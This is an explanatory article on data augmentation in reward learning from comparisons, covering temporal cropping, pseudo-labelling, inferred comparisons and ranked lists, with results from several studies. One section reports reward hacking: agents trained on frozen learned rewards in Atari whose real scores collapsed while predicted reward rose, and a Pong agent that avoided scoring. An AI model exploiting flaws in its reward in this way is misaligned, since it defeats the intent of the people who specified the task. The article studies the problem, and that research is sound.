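# Data augmentation in reward learning: why gains on fixed data can fail when policy and reward are trained together

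## How reward models and policies are trained from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, to collect as much reward as possible. For many tasks, nobody can write that reward down. But a person who could not define a good backflip in code can still watch two short clips and say which looks more like one. Reward learning from comparisons turns these judgments into a reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made the method work with deep neural networks. With 700 comparisons per task, their simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real reward function. The human judges spent between half an hour and five hours answering, depending on the experiment.

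Hours of human labelling are expensive, so researchers try to get more out of each comparison. Data augmentation does this by creating extra training examples from existing comparisons or by altering their labels, and it often gives promising results on fixed datasets. *LEASE* (2024), for instance, added comparisons labelled by a model, kept only the confident ones, and got a more accurate reward model from the same small dataset. The practical question is whether a technique that raises held-out accuracy (the share of unseen comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly) on a fixed dataset should also be used when the policy and the reward model train together.

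The 2022 paper on SURF, a method that adds machine-labelled comparisons, reported gains when the policy and reward model were trained together. But when Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared SURF with three other methods on a simulated running cheetah, using a teacher that made mistakes, SURF often came last. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, they say it is plausible that a reward model that labels its own training data amplifies the teacher's errors.

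### From a verdict to a reward

A segment is a short sequence of states and actions (s₁, a₁), …, (s_H, a_H) that lasts a second or two on video. A judge watches segments A and B and gives a label y, which is 1 if A is better, 0 if B is better, and 0.5 for a tie. The reward model is a neural network r̂ that scores each state and action together, and a segment's total is the sum of its scores, R(A) = r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H). The network is trained only on the labels for pairs of segments, without a correct score for any single step.

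The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects totals to verdicts. It makes the probability that the judge prefers A a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' Elo points predicting who wins. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all comparisons:

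L = −[y · log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) · log(1 − P(A ≻ B))]

*PrefO2O* (2026) still uses this formulation, nine years after Christiano and colleagues.

For example, suppose segments A and B have three steps each. The current reward model scores the steps of A at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, a total of 0.8, and the steps of B at 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that the judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or about 0.62. The loss is −log 0.62, about 0.47, if the judge picks A, and −log 0.38, about 0.97, if the judge picks B.

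The slope of the loss with respect to R(A) is P − y. When the judge picks A, the slope has a magnitude of 0.38, and training pushes A's total up and B's total down with equal strength. All three steps get the same push, even if the third step of A was a stumble and the judge liked only the second. When the judge picks B, the push reverses direction and its magnitude is 0.62. A mistaken label on a pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore has a larger effect than a correct label would.

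If the segments are equally long, adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change the formula's result, because the formula uses only the difference between totals. Implementations therefore rescale the learned reward before the policy uses it.

Augmentation changes what goes into this loss. Four techniques recur in the literature:

- Temporal cropping cuts shorter pieces out of two compared segments and keeps the original label.
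- Pseudo-labelling has the reward model answer comparisons that no judge has seen, then trains it on those answers.
- Inferred comparisons follow from existing ones: if A beats B and B beats C, the pair A and C joins the dataset with A as the winner.
- Label smoothing replaces a certain label, such as 1, with a softer one, such as 0.95.

### Who answers, and what counts as success

Collecting thousands of human comparisons for every variant of an algorithm would be slow, so most experiments use a scripted teacher, a program that adds up each segment's reward under the task's real reward function and picks the segment with the larger total. The learner receives only these choices. The experimenter can also use the real function to compute the policy's true return, which is the total reward it earns under that function.

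A scripted teacher that never errs does not represent people well, so *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced several that are flawed. One flips its answer with probability 0.1. Another gives less weight to the early part of a clip, as a person who remembers the ending best might. Others declare ties or skip pairs in which neither segment shows anything worthwhile. Li and colleagues went further, with teachers whose mistakes are concentrated on particular kinds of pairs, such as segments that look alike. Testing with people remains limited. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) cites a review of work from 2012 to 2024 in which fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested with human participants other than their own authors.

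Held-out accuracy is the fraction of test comparisons that the reward model predicts correctly, with every comparison counted equally. These comparisons usually come from the same pool as the training set. True return depends instead on the states the policy visits, and training moves the policy toward the states that the reward model scores highest. How much the two measures diverge depends on how the policy is trained.

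### Three settings

The literature uses "offline" for different setups. In *PrefMoE* (2026), it means that the reward model and the policy both learn from fixed data. Kharyal and colleagues use "offline feedback" to mean that the set of labels is fixed, but the policy then trains in a live simulator. An augmentation technique can behave differently in the two cases, so it helps to give them separate names.

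| Setting | Comparisons | Reward model during policy training | Policy's experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | Fixed set | Fixed | Fixed recordings |
| Frozen reward | Fixed set | Fixed | New, from the environment |
| Joint training | Growing set, on the policy's own behaviour | Changing | New, from the environment |

PrefMoE follows the usual fully offline method. It trains a reward model on the comparisons, uses it to assign a reward to every recorded transition, and then trains a policy on the recordings. The reward model can be wrong. Another common problem, described in *RENEW* (2026), is that the policy may have to act in states the data covers poorly, where its errors compound because it cannot collect corrective data.

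In offline training, the reward may also have little effect on the policy. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced all the rewards in standard offline datasets with zeros or another constant. On many of these datasets, the resulting policies did as well as policies trained on the true reward, or better, mostly because of the quality of the recordings. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result across 12 offline tasks, where reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences led to policies of much the same quality. A good policy score in this setting is therefore weak evidence for the reward model or any augmentation used to train it.

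Once the policy acts in the environment, it can produce behaviour that appears nowhere in the comparisons, and training will push it towards any behaviour that the reward model overrates. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They took the reward model from their most successful run on each of nine Atari games, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not significantly improve on the originals in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, with the actual score collapsing while predicted reward rose.

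Christiano and colleagues saw a milder version when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. Their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. Training length also matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) found that its corrected rewards mostly remained effective when new policies trained on them, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance deteriorated once training ran far longer than it had during the correction.

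In **joint training**, the policy trains for a while, the judge compares segments of its latest behaviour, the reward model updates, and the loop repeats. The judge can mark down a loophole soon after the policy starts using it. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the feedback. On that evidence, joint training is safer.

When the reward model and policy are trained together, the reward for a given action changes while the policy is still learning from it, a problem known as nonstationarity. The policy also determines which behaviour is compared. If the reward model wrongly gives some useful behaviour a low score, the policy may stop producing it, and then judges can't correct the score because they no longer see that behaviour.

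A good final policy does not prove that the reward model is good. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a policy for a simulated cheetah jointly with its reward model, then froze the reward model and trained fresh policies on it. The more training the original policy got between rounds of labelling, the better it performed and the worse the fresh policies did. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons covered mostly good behaviour, so the reward model gave little useful guidance to an untrained policy.

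Training a language model from human feedback usually matches the frozen-reward setting. Developers fit a reward model to pairs of responses with the same Bradley–Terry loss and then, as in *PERSA* (2026), optimise the language model against it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Direct preference optimisation is closer to the fully offline setting because it uses only fixed responses. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) contrasts it with learning from the model's own samples. Developers who gather new comparisons on the current model's responses between rounds are doing joint training.

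### One cycle of PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) built a joint-training loop in *PEBBLE*. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) lists successors that changed how the agent explores, which pairs the judge compares, and how bad labels are filtered out. Li and colleagues and Kharyal and colleagues still used PEBBLE as a baseline in 2026.

Training starts without a learned reward model. A new agent moves aimlessly, so a person's comparison of two clips of its behaviour gives it very little information. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps on exploration, using a temporary reward that grows with the distance between the current state and its near neighbours among the states already visited. The agent learns varied behaviours in this phase, but not yet the task.

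To choose queries, PEBBLE draws a large batch of segment pairs from the agent's experience and keeps those whose predicted preference is closest to 50–50, where a label should be most informative. Another method uses a reward ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different starting points, and picks the pairs on which the models disagree most. PEBBLE trains an ensemble of three whichever method it uses, to make the learned reward more stable. Ensembles can also reduce how much a policy exploits errors in the learned reward. In a small two-room world, McKinney and colleagues found that single networks gave spuriously high scores to states that the comparisons barely covered. When they used the average of five networks, every fresh policy did at least as well as the original.

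The judge then labels the chosen pairs. In the Walker and Cheetah tasks with a budget of 1,400 comparisons, the judge labeled 140 pairs of 50-step segments every 20,000 steps, for ten sessions in all. After each session, the reward models train on all the labels collected so far, using the cross-entropy loss above. A squashing function keeps each step's score between −1 and 1.

Each update to the reward model leaves the agent's past experience with outdated rewards. PEBBLE stores every transition (state, action, next state, reward) in a replay buffer, which the policy learns from repeatedly. If the old reward model scored a lunge at 0.6 and the new one scores it at −0.2, the policy would keep learning from the 0.6 unless the stored reward were corrected. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by using algorithms that learn only from recent experience, but these algorithms need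 far more experience. PEBBLE instead recomputes the reward of every transition in the buffer after each reward model update. Lee and colleagues tested this relabelling separately on a four-legged walking task and found that it significantly improved performance.

The policy update uses soft actor-critic, an algorithm with two parts. A critic Q estimates the long-run reward of taking action a in state s, and training moves that estimate towards

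r̂(s, a) + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α · log π(a′ | s′)]

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the policy π would take there, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts the future. The last term pays the policy for staying somewhat random, with α setting the rate. The actor, which is the policy itself, then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Since r̂ sits inside the critic's target, a stale reward in the buffer would corrupt the estimates directly. After the update the agent goes back to the environment and the cycle repeats. With 1,400 comparisons from an error-free scripted teacher, PEBBLE matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward in three locomotion tasks.

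Augmentation is applied when the reward model is updated. In an offline experiment, this happens once, on the complete dataset. In the Walker runs it would happen ten times, and the first update would use 140 comparisons of an agent that had done little except explore. Relabelling keeps old and new rewards consistent but cannot make them accurate, because it copies any error in the latest reward model to all of the agent's stored experience.

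## Cropping clips and letting the reward model label its own data

With a total budget of 100 comparisons, PEBBLE's first reward model update may use just ten. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) added temporal cropping and pseudo-labelling to PEBBLE to try to get more out of budgets of this size.

SURF used both techniques while training the policy and reward together, so it directly tests whether augmentation can help in that setting. It helped in Window Open, a simulated robot-arm task. With 400 comparisons from an error-free scripted teacher, SURF succeeded almost every time, matching soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE succeeded about half the time. PEBBLE needed 2,500 comparisons, about six times as many, to do as well as SURF. Park and colleagues ran both methods at 400 comparisons but took the 2,500 figure from the original PEBBLE paper, so the sixfold saving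 compares separate experiments.

### How cropping works

SURF crops a compared pair in four steps:

1. Take two clips of H steps each, with their label.
2. Draw a new length H′ at random between a minimum and a maximum.
3. Draw a starting point for each clip separately, anywhere that leaves room for H′ steps.
4. Cut H′ steps from each clip at its starting point, and keep the label.

Both pieces must be the same length because the Bradley–Terry model compares total rewards, and a longer piece would have more steps to add up. Park and colleagues cropped 60-step clips to 45–55 steps and drew a new crop each time a pair came up in training.

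These settings allow 1,441 different crops of a single comparison. The crops overlap heavily, and all of them include the middle 30 steps of each clip, so cropping adds much less information than 1,441 new comparisons would. It mainly trains the reward model to rank a pair the same way however the ends are trimmed.

### When a crop changes the winner

Cropping assumes that the labeler would have the same preference between the shorter clips. Park and colleagues offer the intuition that a person would probably keep the same preference between two clips if they were slightly shifted or resized.

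Cropping can make a preference label wrong. Suppose clip A earns true rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 over five steps, and clip B earns 1 at every step. A wins by 10 to 5. A has three possible crops of three consecutive steps, and two of them miss the last step and total 0. Every three-step crop of B totals 3. Those two crops of A should therefore lose to any crop of B, but they keep A's label as the winner.

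This example exaggerates the problem on purpose. All of A's reward is in its last step, and the crop discards 40% of the clip, whereas SURF discards between 8% and 25%. But SURF's crops can remove the step that decided the label more often than those percentages suggest. If a 60-step clip earned its only reward at the last step, about 90% of SURF's crops would miss it, because only one starting point for each crop length includes that step. If the decisive step were equally likely to be anywhere in the clip, one crop in six would miss it.

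The label is much more likely to stay correct after cropping when reward builds up steadily. If every step earns between 0 and 1, SURF's cropping can remove at most 15 points from the preferred clip's total, so a clip that leads by more than 15 over 60 steps still leads after any crop. Reward builds up almost steadily in walking and running tasks. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the true reward in the simulated cheetah task rises in proportion to forward speed, up to 10 metres per second. One stretch of a steady run therefore earns about as much as another of the same length.

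Cropping can make a label wrong when a task's outcome depends on a single event. For example, a robot arm that presses a button and then lets it spring back has failed, but a crop that ends before the release shows a success. The effect also depends on who judged the clip. If that person remembers the ending best, cropping the end removes the part that decided their judgment.

The risk also changes during training. When an agent has just begun to succeed by accident, its clips will contain one good moment, which cropping may remove. Once the agent is competent, two clips may differ so little that losing a few steps reverses their order. Hu and colleagues note that pairs drawn from a very small pool of recent behaviour are likely to be similar. Mistakes on such pairs probably do less damage, since both clips should have nearly the same total reward.

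A wrong crop doesn't always hurt the policy, either. In the example, it raises the scores of the four steps in A that earned nothing. This rewards wandering if the agent was wandering, but if the agent was approaching the goal, it could help the policy learn by giving some credit before the agent arrives. Hu and colleagues saw policies trained on learned rewards sometimes improve faster than policies trained on the true reward. They suggest the learned reward carried information about longer stretches of behaviour, although they did not attribute this to cropping.

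### Cropping in joint training

Park and colleagues tested cropping separately on Walker with 100 comparisons, averaging over five runs. It improved PEBBLE both with and without pseudo-labels. They then varied how far crop lengths could differ from the middle length, from 2 steps either way up to 20. Every version beat PEBBLE, though 20 did slightly worse than 10. Cropping also helped on its own in Window Open with 400 comparisons and in Hammer, another robot-arm task, with 10,000.

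So in these tasks the benefit of cropping outweighed any label errors it caused. But none of them tests the single-event case well, because Walker gives reward throughout a clip and the robot-arm tasks give partial credit for progress towards the goal.

Changing the states themselves worked less well. Multiplying all the states in a clip by the same random number, between 0.8 and 1.2, helped on Walker less than cropping did. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made performance worse than PEBBLE without augmentation. Park and colleagues suspect that the noisy inputs caused the drop. The numbers in a Walker state describe its posture and motion, so a large enough shift may describe a different posture that the judge never saw. Combining either technique with cropping did no better than cropping alone.

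QPA, a method from Hu and colleagues, mainly changes which clips the judge sees, but it also takes 20 cropped pairs from each comparison at every training step, where SURF takes one. It shortens 50-step clips to between 35 and 45 steps. Adding these crops to the rest of QPA improved the policy in most tasks, but not all. Hu and colleagues also compared 0, 10, 20 and 100 crops per comparison on locomotion tasks. Twenty usually worked well, and using more did not reliably help. This makes sense if crops of the same comparison mostly repeat the same information.

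When the agent sees images, there is another way to vary a clip without shortening it. Verma and Kambhampati (2023), in *A State Augmentation based approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare each frame with the one before it and treat the pixels that changed as the important ones. The idea is to blur the rest of the picture, since a judge's preference should not depend on the background. They train the reward model on the blurred clips with the original labels, and add a penalty whenever a blurred frame gets a different score from the original:

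L = L(comparisons) + 0.6 · L(difference between original and blurred scores)

The method assumes that only moving things matter. A target that stays still would be blurred, which could teach the reward model to ignore it. The paper's text also describes blurring the background, but the printed formula blurs the pixels that changed.

Verma and Kambhampati added the technique to PEBBLE and tested it on Mountain Car, a four-legged walking task and a robot-arm task. The combination beat PEBBLE alone on all three, with the biggest gains early in training. They call the investigation preliminary, but it supports the view that augmentation can help a reward model during joint training, at least when the change leaves the relevant part of the clip unaltered.

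### How the reward model labels new pairs

The agent's replay buffer holds far more behaviour than any judge could compare. SURF draws on it each time it updates the reward model:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pairs, and μ times as many unlabelled pairs.
2. For each unlabelled pair, calculate the probability that each clip wins under the current reward model, and label the likelier one as the winner.
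3. Drop the pair unless that probability is above a threshold τ.
4. Crop the labelled and unlabelled pairs as described above.
5. Update the reward model on the combined loss L(judge's labels) + λ · L(pseudo-labels).

Park and colleagues used these settings:

| Setting | Agent receives state measurements | Agent receives images |
|---|---|---|
| Clip length before cropping | 60 | 60 (Cheetah), 54 (others) |
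| Clip length after cropping | 45–55 | 45–55 (Cheetah), 48–52 (others) |
| Unlabelled batch ratio μ | 4 | 1 |
| Confidence threshold τ | 0.999 (Window Open, Sweep Into, Cheetah), 0.99 (others) | 0.99 |
| Loss weight λ | 1 | 1 (Cheetah), 0.1 (others) |

For budgets below 1,000 comparisons, SURF collects 100 unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. If the judge labels ten pairs in a session, the reward model therefore has another 1,000 to label.

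A threshold of 0.99 requires only a small difference in reward per step. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6 between the reward model's totals for the two clips. Over 60 steps, that is less than 0.08 per step, on a scale where each step can score from −1 to 1. A threshold of 0.999 requires a total difference of about 6.9, and 0.95 requires about 2.9. Because the threshold only measures how far apart the reward model scores the clips, a model that is consistently wrong about some behaviour can pass any of these thresholds.

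Without cropping, a pseudo-label can never correct the ranking of the pair it came from, because it always pushes up the total of the clip that the reward model already ranks higher, relative to the other. The slope of the loss is P − y, so when the model ranks a pair with a probability of 0.99, this push has a strength of only 0.01.

The benefit has to come from other effects of training. SURF labels the full clips but trains on the crops. If the model's scores for two cropped clips are much closer together than its scores for the full clips, the update is larger, and the model learns to score the parts consistently with the whole. Updating the network on one pair also changes its scores for similar states in other pairs. With only 100 real labels, many reward functions fit equally well, and pseudo-labels favour the ones that clearly separate most of the agent's behaviour. This helps if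 the early rankings are mostly right.

The pseudo-labels seem to have been right often enough to help on Walker. With 100 comparisons, pseudo-labelling alone significantly improved both how fast PEBBLE's policy learned and how well it eventually performed. Park and colleagues also tested the full method with 50, 100, 200 and 400 comparisons. It helped in every case, and it helped most with 50 or 100.

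In the Walker experiments, pseudo-labelling thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but performance dropped at 0.95. It also dropped slightly when the unlabelled batch was seven times the size of the labelled one, the largest ratio Park and colleagues tried. They think the reward model overfitted to the unlabelled data. The loss weight λ made more difference than the other settings, and they left it at 1 without tuning it.

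### Pseudo-labels with fixed data

*LEASE* uses pseudo-labels in offline training. It first trains a model on the recordings to predict the next state. The policy then acts inside this model to produce new clips. Three reward models label pairs of these clips, and *LEASE* keeps a pair only if the reward models' average confidence is high and their predictions are close.

The sets of comparisons and recordings never grow, but the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains, so LEASE sits between the fully offline setting and joint training. It gets no new behaviour from the real environment, and it has no judge who could correct the reward model's mistakes.

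The main experiment tested LEASE against the same method without augmentation, using 100 comparisons for each. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. CQL and IQL are standard algorithms for training a policy on recordings.

| Tasks and policy algorithm | 100 comparisons | 100 comparisons plus pseudo-labels | 2,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
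| Locomotion, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

The averages improved in all four cases, but the locomotion result with CQL looks better than it is. About two-thirds of the gain came from one of its six datasets, a mix of medium and expert walking, where scores varied widely between runs. When the LEASE researchers gave an existing offline method the same 100 comparisons, it averaged 62.8, which leaves LEASE a much smaller advantage.

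Keeping every pseudo-label, however doubtful, produced reward models that predicted rewards in a narrow range and were much less accurate than models trained on the 100 real comparisons alone. Policies sometimes performed worse too. On a mixed-quality cheetah dataset with IQL, the score was 59.1 without pseudo-labels, 54.5 with all of them and 60.2 with the selected ones.

Bad pseudo-labels can do harm even when the comparisons are fixed. If a method with pseudo-labels does poorly in joint training, that alone doesn't show that the interaction between policy and reward caused the problem. In joint training, the errors may also feed back through the policy's behaviour.

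In three robot-hand datasets, selection raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels only from 85.4% to 87.4%. The confidence threshold for these tasks was 0.95, so if the figures describe the labels that passed it, the reward models were noticeably overconfident.

A stricter threshold isn't always better, and one that works in one setting is a poor guide to another. On a medium-quality walking dataset, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 lowered the CQL policy's score from 78.4 to 70.6, which was worse than using no pseudo-labels. On expert recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, the same change raised the score from 127.0 to 130.6. According to *LEASE*, this is because strict selection improves the labels but leaves fewer of them, covering a narrower range of behaviour. SURF did worse when its threshold was lowered to 0.95.

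### Asking a language model instead

One weakness of pseudo-labels is that they come from the model being trained. Tu, Sun and colleagues (2025) took labels from an outside source in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*. They replaced PEBBLE's scripted teacher with GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, and converted each clip into a text description of the positions of the robot arm and nearby objects.

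At first, the language model agreed with the scripted teacher on only 58.2% of pairs in a task where the arm has to press a button. That is not much better than chance, and the policy never became good at the task. Early in training, both clips in a pair usually showed failures, and neither was much better than the other.

Tu and colleagues asked about every pair twice, reversing the order of the clips the second time, and discarded the pair if the answers conflicted. Agreement rose to 64.8%. Recording the conflicting pairs as ties instead gave worse results because there were so many of them early on.

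Tu and colleagues then asked the language model to write a better version of the preferred clip, starting from the same state. They added the invented clip to the dataset, labeled as preferred over the real one. It didn't have to be physically possible, because only the reward model trained on it. Agreement on the real pairs rose to 72.3%, even though the instructions for judging them had not changed. They attribute the rise to the improving policy, which produced more varied clips that were easier to tell apart.

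On eight robot-arm tasks, the complete method did about as well as PEBBLE with a scripted teacher, and sometimes better, though it learned more slowly on some tasks. Success rates were notably poor when Tu and colleagues removed the invented clips. When they instead kept those clips and removed the labels on real ones, the policy often improved quickly and then became unstable.

In joint training, an invented clip can show the reward model what success looks like before the agent has achieved it. But it gives the model much less information about the agent's current mistakes, which change as the policy learns. Judging real clips, even at about 70% accuracy, seems to have kept the reward model up to date on those mistakes.

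### Later comparisons of SURF and PEBBLE

Park and colleagues reported gains for SURF on all six of their robot-arm tasks and all three locomotion tasks. Other researchers have since used both methods as baselines, with less consistent results. The table shows average final returns over five runs in each study. The budgets in brackets apply to Hu and colleagues' experiments.

| Task | PEBBLE, Kharyal and colleagues (2026) | SURF, Kharyal and colleagues (2026) | PEBBLE, Hu and colleagues (2023) | SURF, Hu and colleagues (2023) |
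|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk (100) | 246 | 367 | 389 | 611 |
| Walker, stand | 154 | 293 | – | – |
| Cheetah, run (100) | 464 | 496 | 521 | 462 |
| Quadruped, walk (1,000) | 107 | 142 | 491 | 458 |
| Quadruped, run (1,000) | 215 | 120 | 410 | 431 |
| Humanoid, stand (10,000) | 30 | 5 | 385 | 333 |

Kharyal and colleagues found SURF ahead on four tasks and behind on two, Quadruped run and Humanoid stand. They tested whether their own method beat each baseline, but not whether the baselines differed from each other. On Quadruped run, the returns varied so much between runs that the gap could easily be due to chance. On Humanoid stand, neither baseline learned much compared with their own method, which reached 537.

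In Hu and colleagues' tests, SURF scored lower on three of the five locomotion tasks in the table and on all three of their robot-arm tasks. Its success rates on the robot-arm tasks were 51% against 74% for unlocking a door, 47% against 58% for opening a drawer and 50% against 80% for opening a door, with standard deviations of around 40 percentage points. In further runs with fewer comparisons, SURF scored higher every time. On Humanoid stand, for example, it averaged 45 against 28 with 5,000 comparisons, although it had scored lower with 10,000.

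SURF has a clear and repeated advantage only on Walker walk, which is also where Park and colleagues did most of their detailed testing. Its results on the two Quadruped tasks reverse between the studies. On Humanoid stand, SURF trails in both studies, but five runs are too few to confirm gaps of that size. The teachers in all these experiments made no errors, unlike the one in Li and colleagues' cheetah experiments, where SURF often came last.

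None of these comparisons separates cropping from pseudo-labelling, so we can't tell which one is responsible when SURF falls behind. Kharyal and colleagues did check the learned rewards on three tasks, measuring how closely each reward's ranking of the agent's trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. SURF's reward scored higher than PEBBLE's on Walker walk (0.54 against 0.47) and lower on Humanoid stand (0.16 against 0.35), and its policy was also better on Walker walk and worse on Humanoid stand. On Cheetah, SURF's reward scored slightly lower (0.84 against 0.88), but its policy had the higher average return.

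## Inferring extra comparisons from rankings

Inferred comparisons rely on transitivity. A judge who prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C will usually also prefer A to C. Unlike a pseudo-label, the label for A and C follows from the judge's answers, so it can correct a reward model that ranks the two clips in the wrong order.

When the model already ranks the clips correctly, an inferred pair adds less training signal than a new answer would. Suppose the model's totals put A 0.5 above B and B 0.5 above C, so A is 1.0 above C. The model then gives A a 0.62 probability of being preferred to B and a 0.73 probability of being preferred to C. Each pair the judge compared pushes its two totals apart with a strength of 0.38, while the inferred pair pushes A and C apart with a strength of 0.27. The pushes on B cancel out. The inferred pair raises the upward push on A from 0.38 to 0.65, and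 the downward push on C by the same amount, so it mainly moves the two ends of the ranking further apart.

An error-free scripted teacher that declares no ties always has transitive preferences, because it gives each clip a single number. People make mistakes, and a group's preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's are consistent. If three judges rank the clips A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In a dataset pooled from these judges, inferring from the first two preferences that A beats C would contradict the majority. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes such cycles as common in real-world scenarios and tests a learning method on them.

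### Chains of comparisons

The usual procedure draws two new clips for every question, so the same clip rarely comes up twice and there is little to infer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduced SeqRank, which reuses one clip from an earlier question each time. There are two versions:

- **Sequential comparison** pairs each new clip with the clip before it.
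- **Root comparison** pairs each new clip with the best clip so far.

Hwang and colleagues illustrate them with ten clips whose true rewards, in order, are 2, 5, 1, 8, 6, 4, 3, 7, 9 and 10. Both versions need nine answers. Sequential comparison can infer extra pairs only while the clips keep getting better or keep getting worse. The run 8, 6, 4, 3 gives six pairs from three answers, and so does the run 3, 7, 9, 10. But we can't infer whether 2 beats 1 from the answers that 5 beats 2 and 5 beats 1. Sequential comparison gives 15 pairs in total. Root comparison gives 26, because each new best clip is also taken to beat every clip that the previous best had beaten.

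That order is favourable. Feedback efficiency, the number of training pairs per answer, is 1 for independent pairs. Hwang and colleagues proved that, for clips in random order, it approaches 1/(e − 2), or about 1.39, with sequential comparison and 2 with root comparison.

The extra pairs are not independent evidence, since several can depend on the same answer. Assuming a judge who is always consistent, Hwang and colleagues found that more pairs make the reward model fit its training data faster. But compared with independent pairs, their guarantee for unseen comparisons tightens more slowly with sequential comparison and at the same rate with root comparison.

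### Building a full ranked list

SeqRank leaves many pairs undecided. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LiRE, which ranks every clip against every other:

1. Start a list with one clip.
2. Draw a new clip and have the judge compare it with one in the middle of the list.
3. If the new clip wins, continue in the upper half. If it loses, continue in the lower half. If the judge declares a tie, put the two clips in the same group and stop.
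4. Repeat until the new clip has a place, then draw another.
5. When the budget runs out, read off every pair in the list. The higher clip gets the win, and clips in the same group get a label of 0.5.

Programmers know this procedure as binary insertion. It spends several answers on each clip, so a fixed budget covers fewer clips. Choi and colleagues call the number of clips per answer sample diversity. They measured it, along with feedback efficiency, on simulated robot-arm tasks:

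| | Independent pairs | SeqRank | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips per answer | 2 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Training pairs per answer | 1 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| Clips covered by 500 answers | 1,000 | about 500 | about 237 |
| Training pairs from 500 answers | 500 | about 1,100 | about 5,700 |

LiRE starts a new list after every 100 answers by default, so 500 answers produce five lists of about 47 clips each. Placing a clip takes about two answers on average, because a list has about nine groups and a tie ends the search early.

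Ties can break transitivity even when the teacher makes no mistakes. Choi and colleagues' scripted teacher declared a tie when two clips' totals differed by less than 12.5, on a scale up to 250. If three clips had totals of 100, 110 and 120, it would tie the first with the second and the second with the third, but prefer the third to the first. If the first and third clips both join the second clip's group, LiRE labels them as equally good.

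### What the list adds on fixed data

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE in the fully offline setting. They recorded the experience of agents learning eight robot-arm tasks until the agents succeeded about half the time. The scripted teacher compared 25-step clips, and the researchers then used IQL to train a policy with the learned reward. Policies trained on a constant reward of zero did poorly on all eight tasks, so the quality of the reward mattered, unlike in the offline datasets that Shin and colleagues examined.

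LiRE also replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with a linear score function:

P(A ≻ B) = R(A) / (R(A) + R(B))

Each step scores between 0 and 2, which keeps the totals positive. The prediction depends on the ratio of the totals instead of their difference, which stretches the learned reward at the high end. The next table separates the effect of this change from the effect of the list. It gives success rates in percent, averaged over six runs, with 500 answers.

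| Task | Zero reward | Pairs, usual formula | List, usual formula | Pairs, linear | List, linear (LiRE) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button-press-topdown | 12 | 10 | 13 | 37 | 67 | 88 |
| Button-press-topdown-wall | 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 79 | 56 |
| Box-close | 1 | 10 | 23 | 11 | 52 | 93 |
| Lever-pull | 1 | 51 | 58 | 70 | 96 | 98 |
| Dial-turn | 16 | 50 | 66 | 77 | 79 | 75 |
| Sweep-into | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 49 | 79 |
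| Sweep | 0 | 80 | 83 | 78 | 78 | 98 |
| Drawer-open | 26 | 98 | 99 | 97 | 99 | 100 |

On button-press-topdown, LiRE reached 67% and the pairwise baseline reached 10%. Using LiRE's linear function raised the baseline to 37%, so the ranked list accounts for the remaining 30 points. When both methods used the linear function, the list helped a great deal on four tasks and made almost no difference on the other four.

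The baseline's 10% is no better than the result with a reward of zero, which suggests that its reward model had hardly learned the task. When Choi and colleagues trained the reward models for 5,000 epochs instead of 300, the baseline with the usual formula rose to 33% on button-press-topdown, and the list with the same formula rose from 13% to 68%. With the longer training, the average over all eight tasks was about 57% for pairs and 75% for the list. So the list can help without the linear function if the reward model is trained for long enough.

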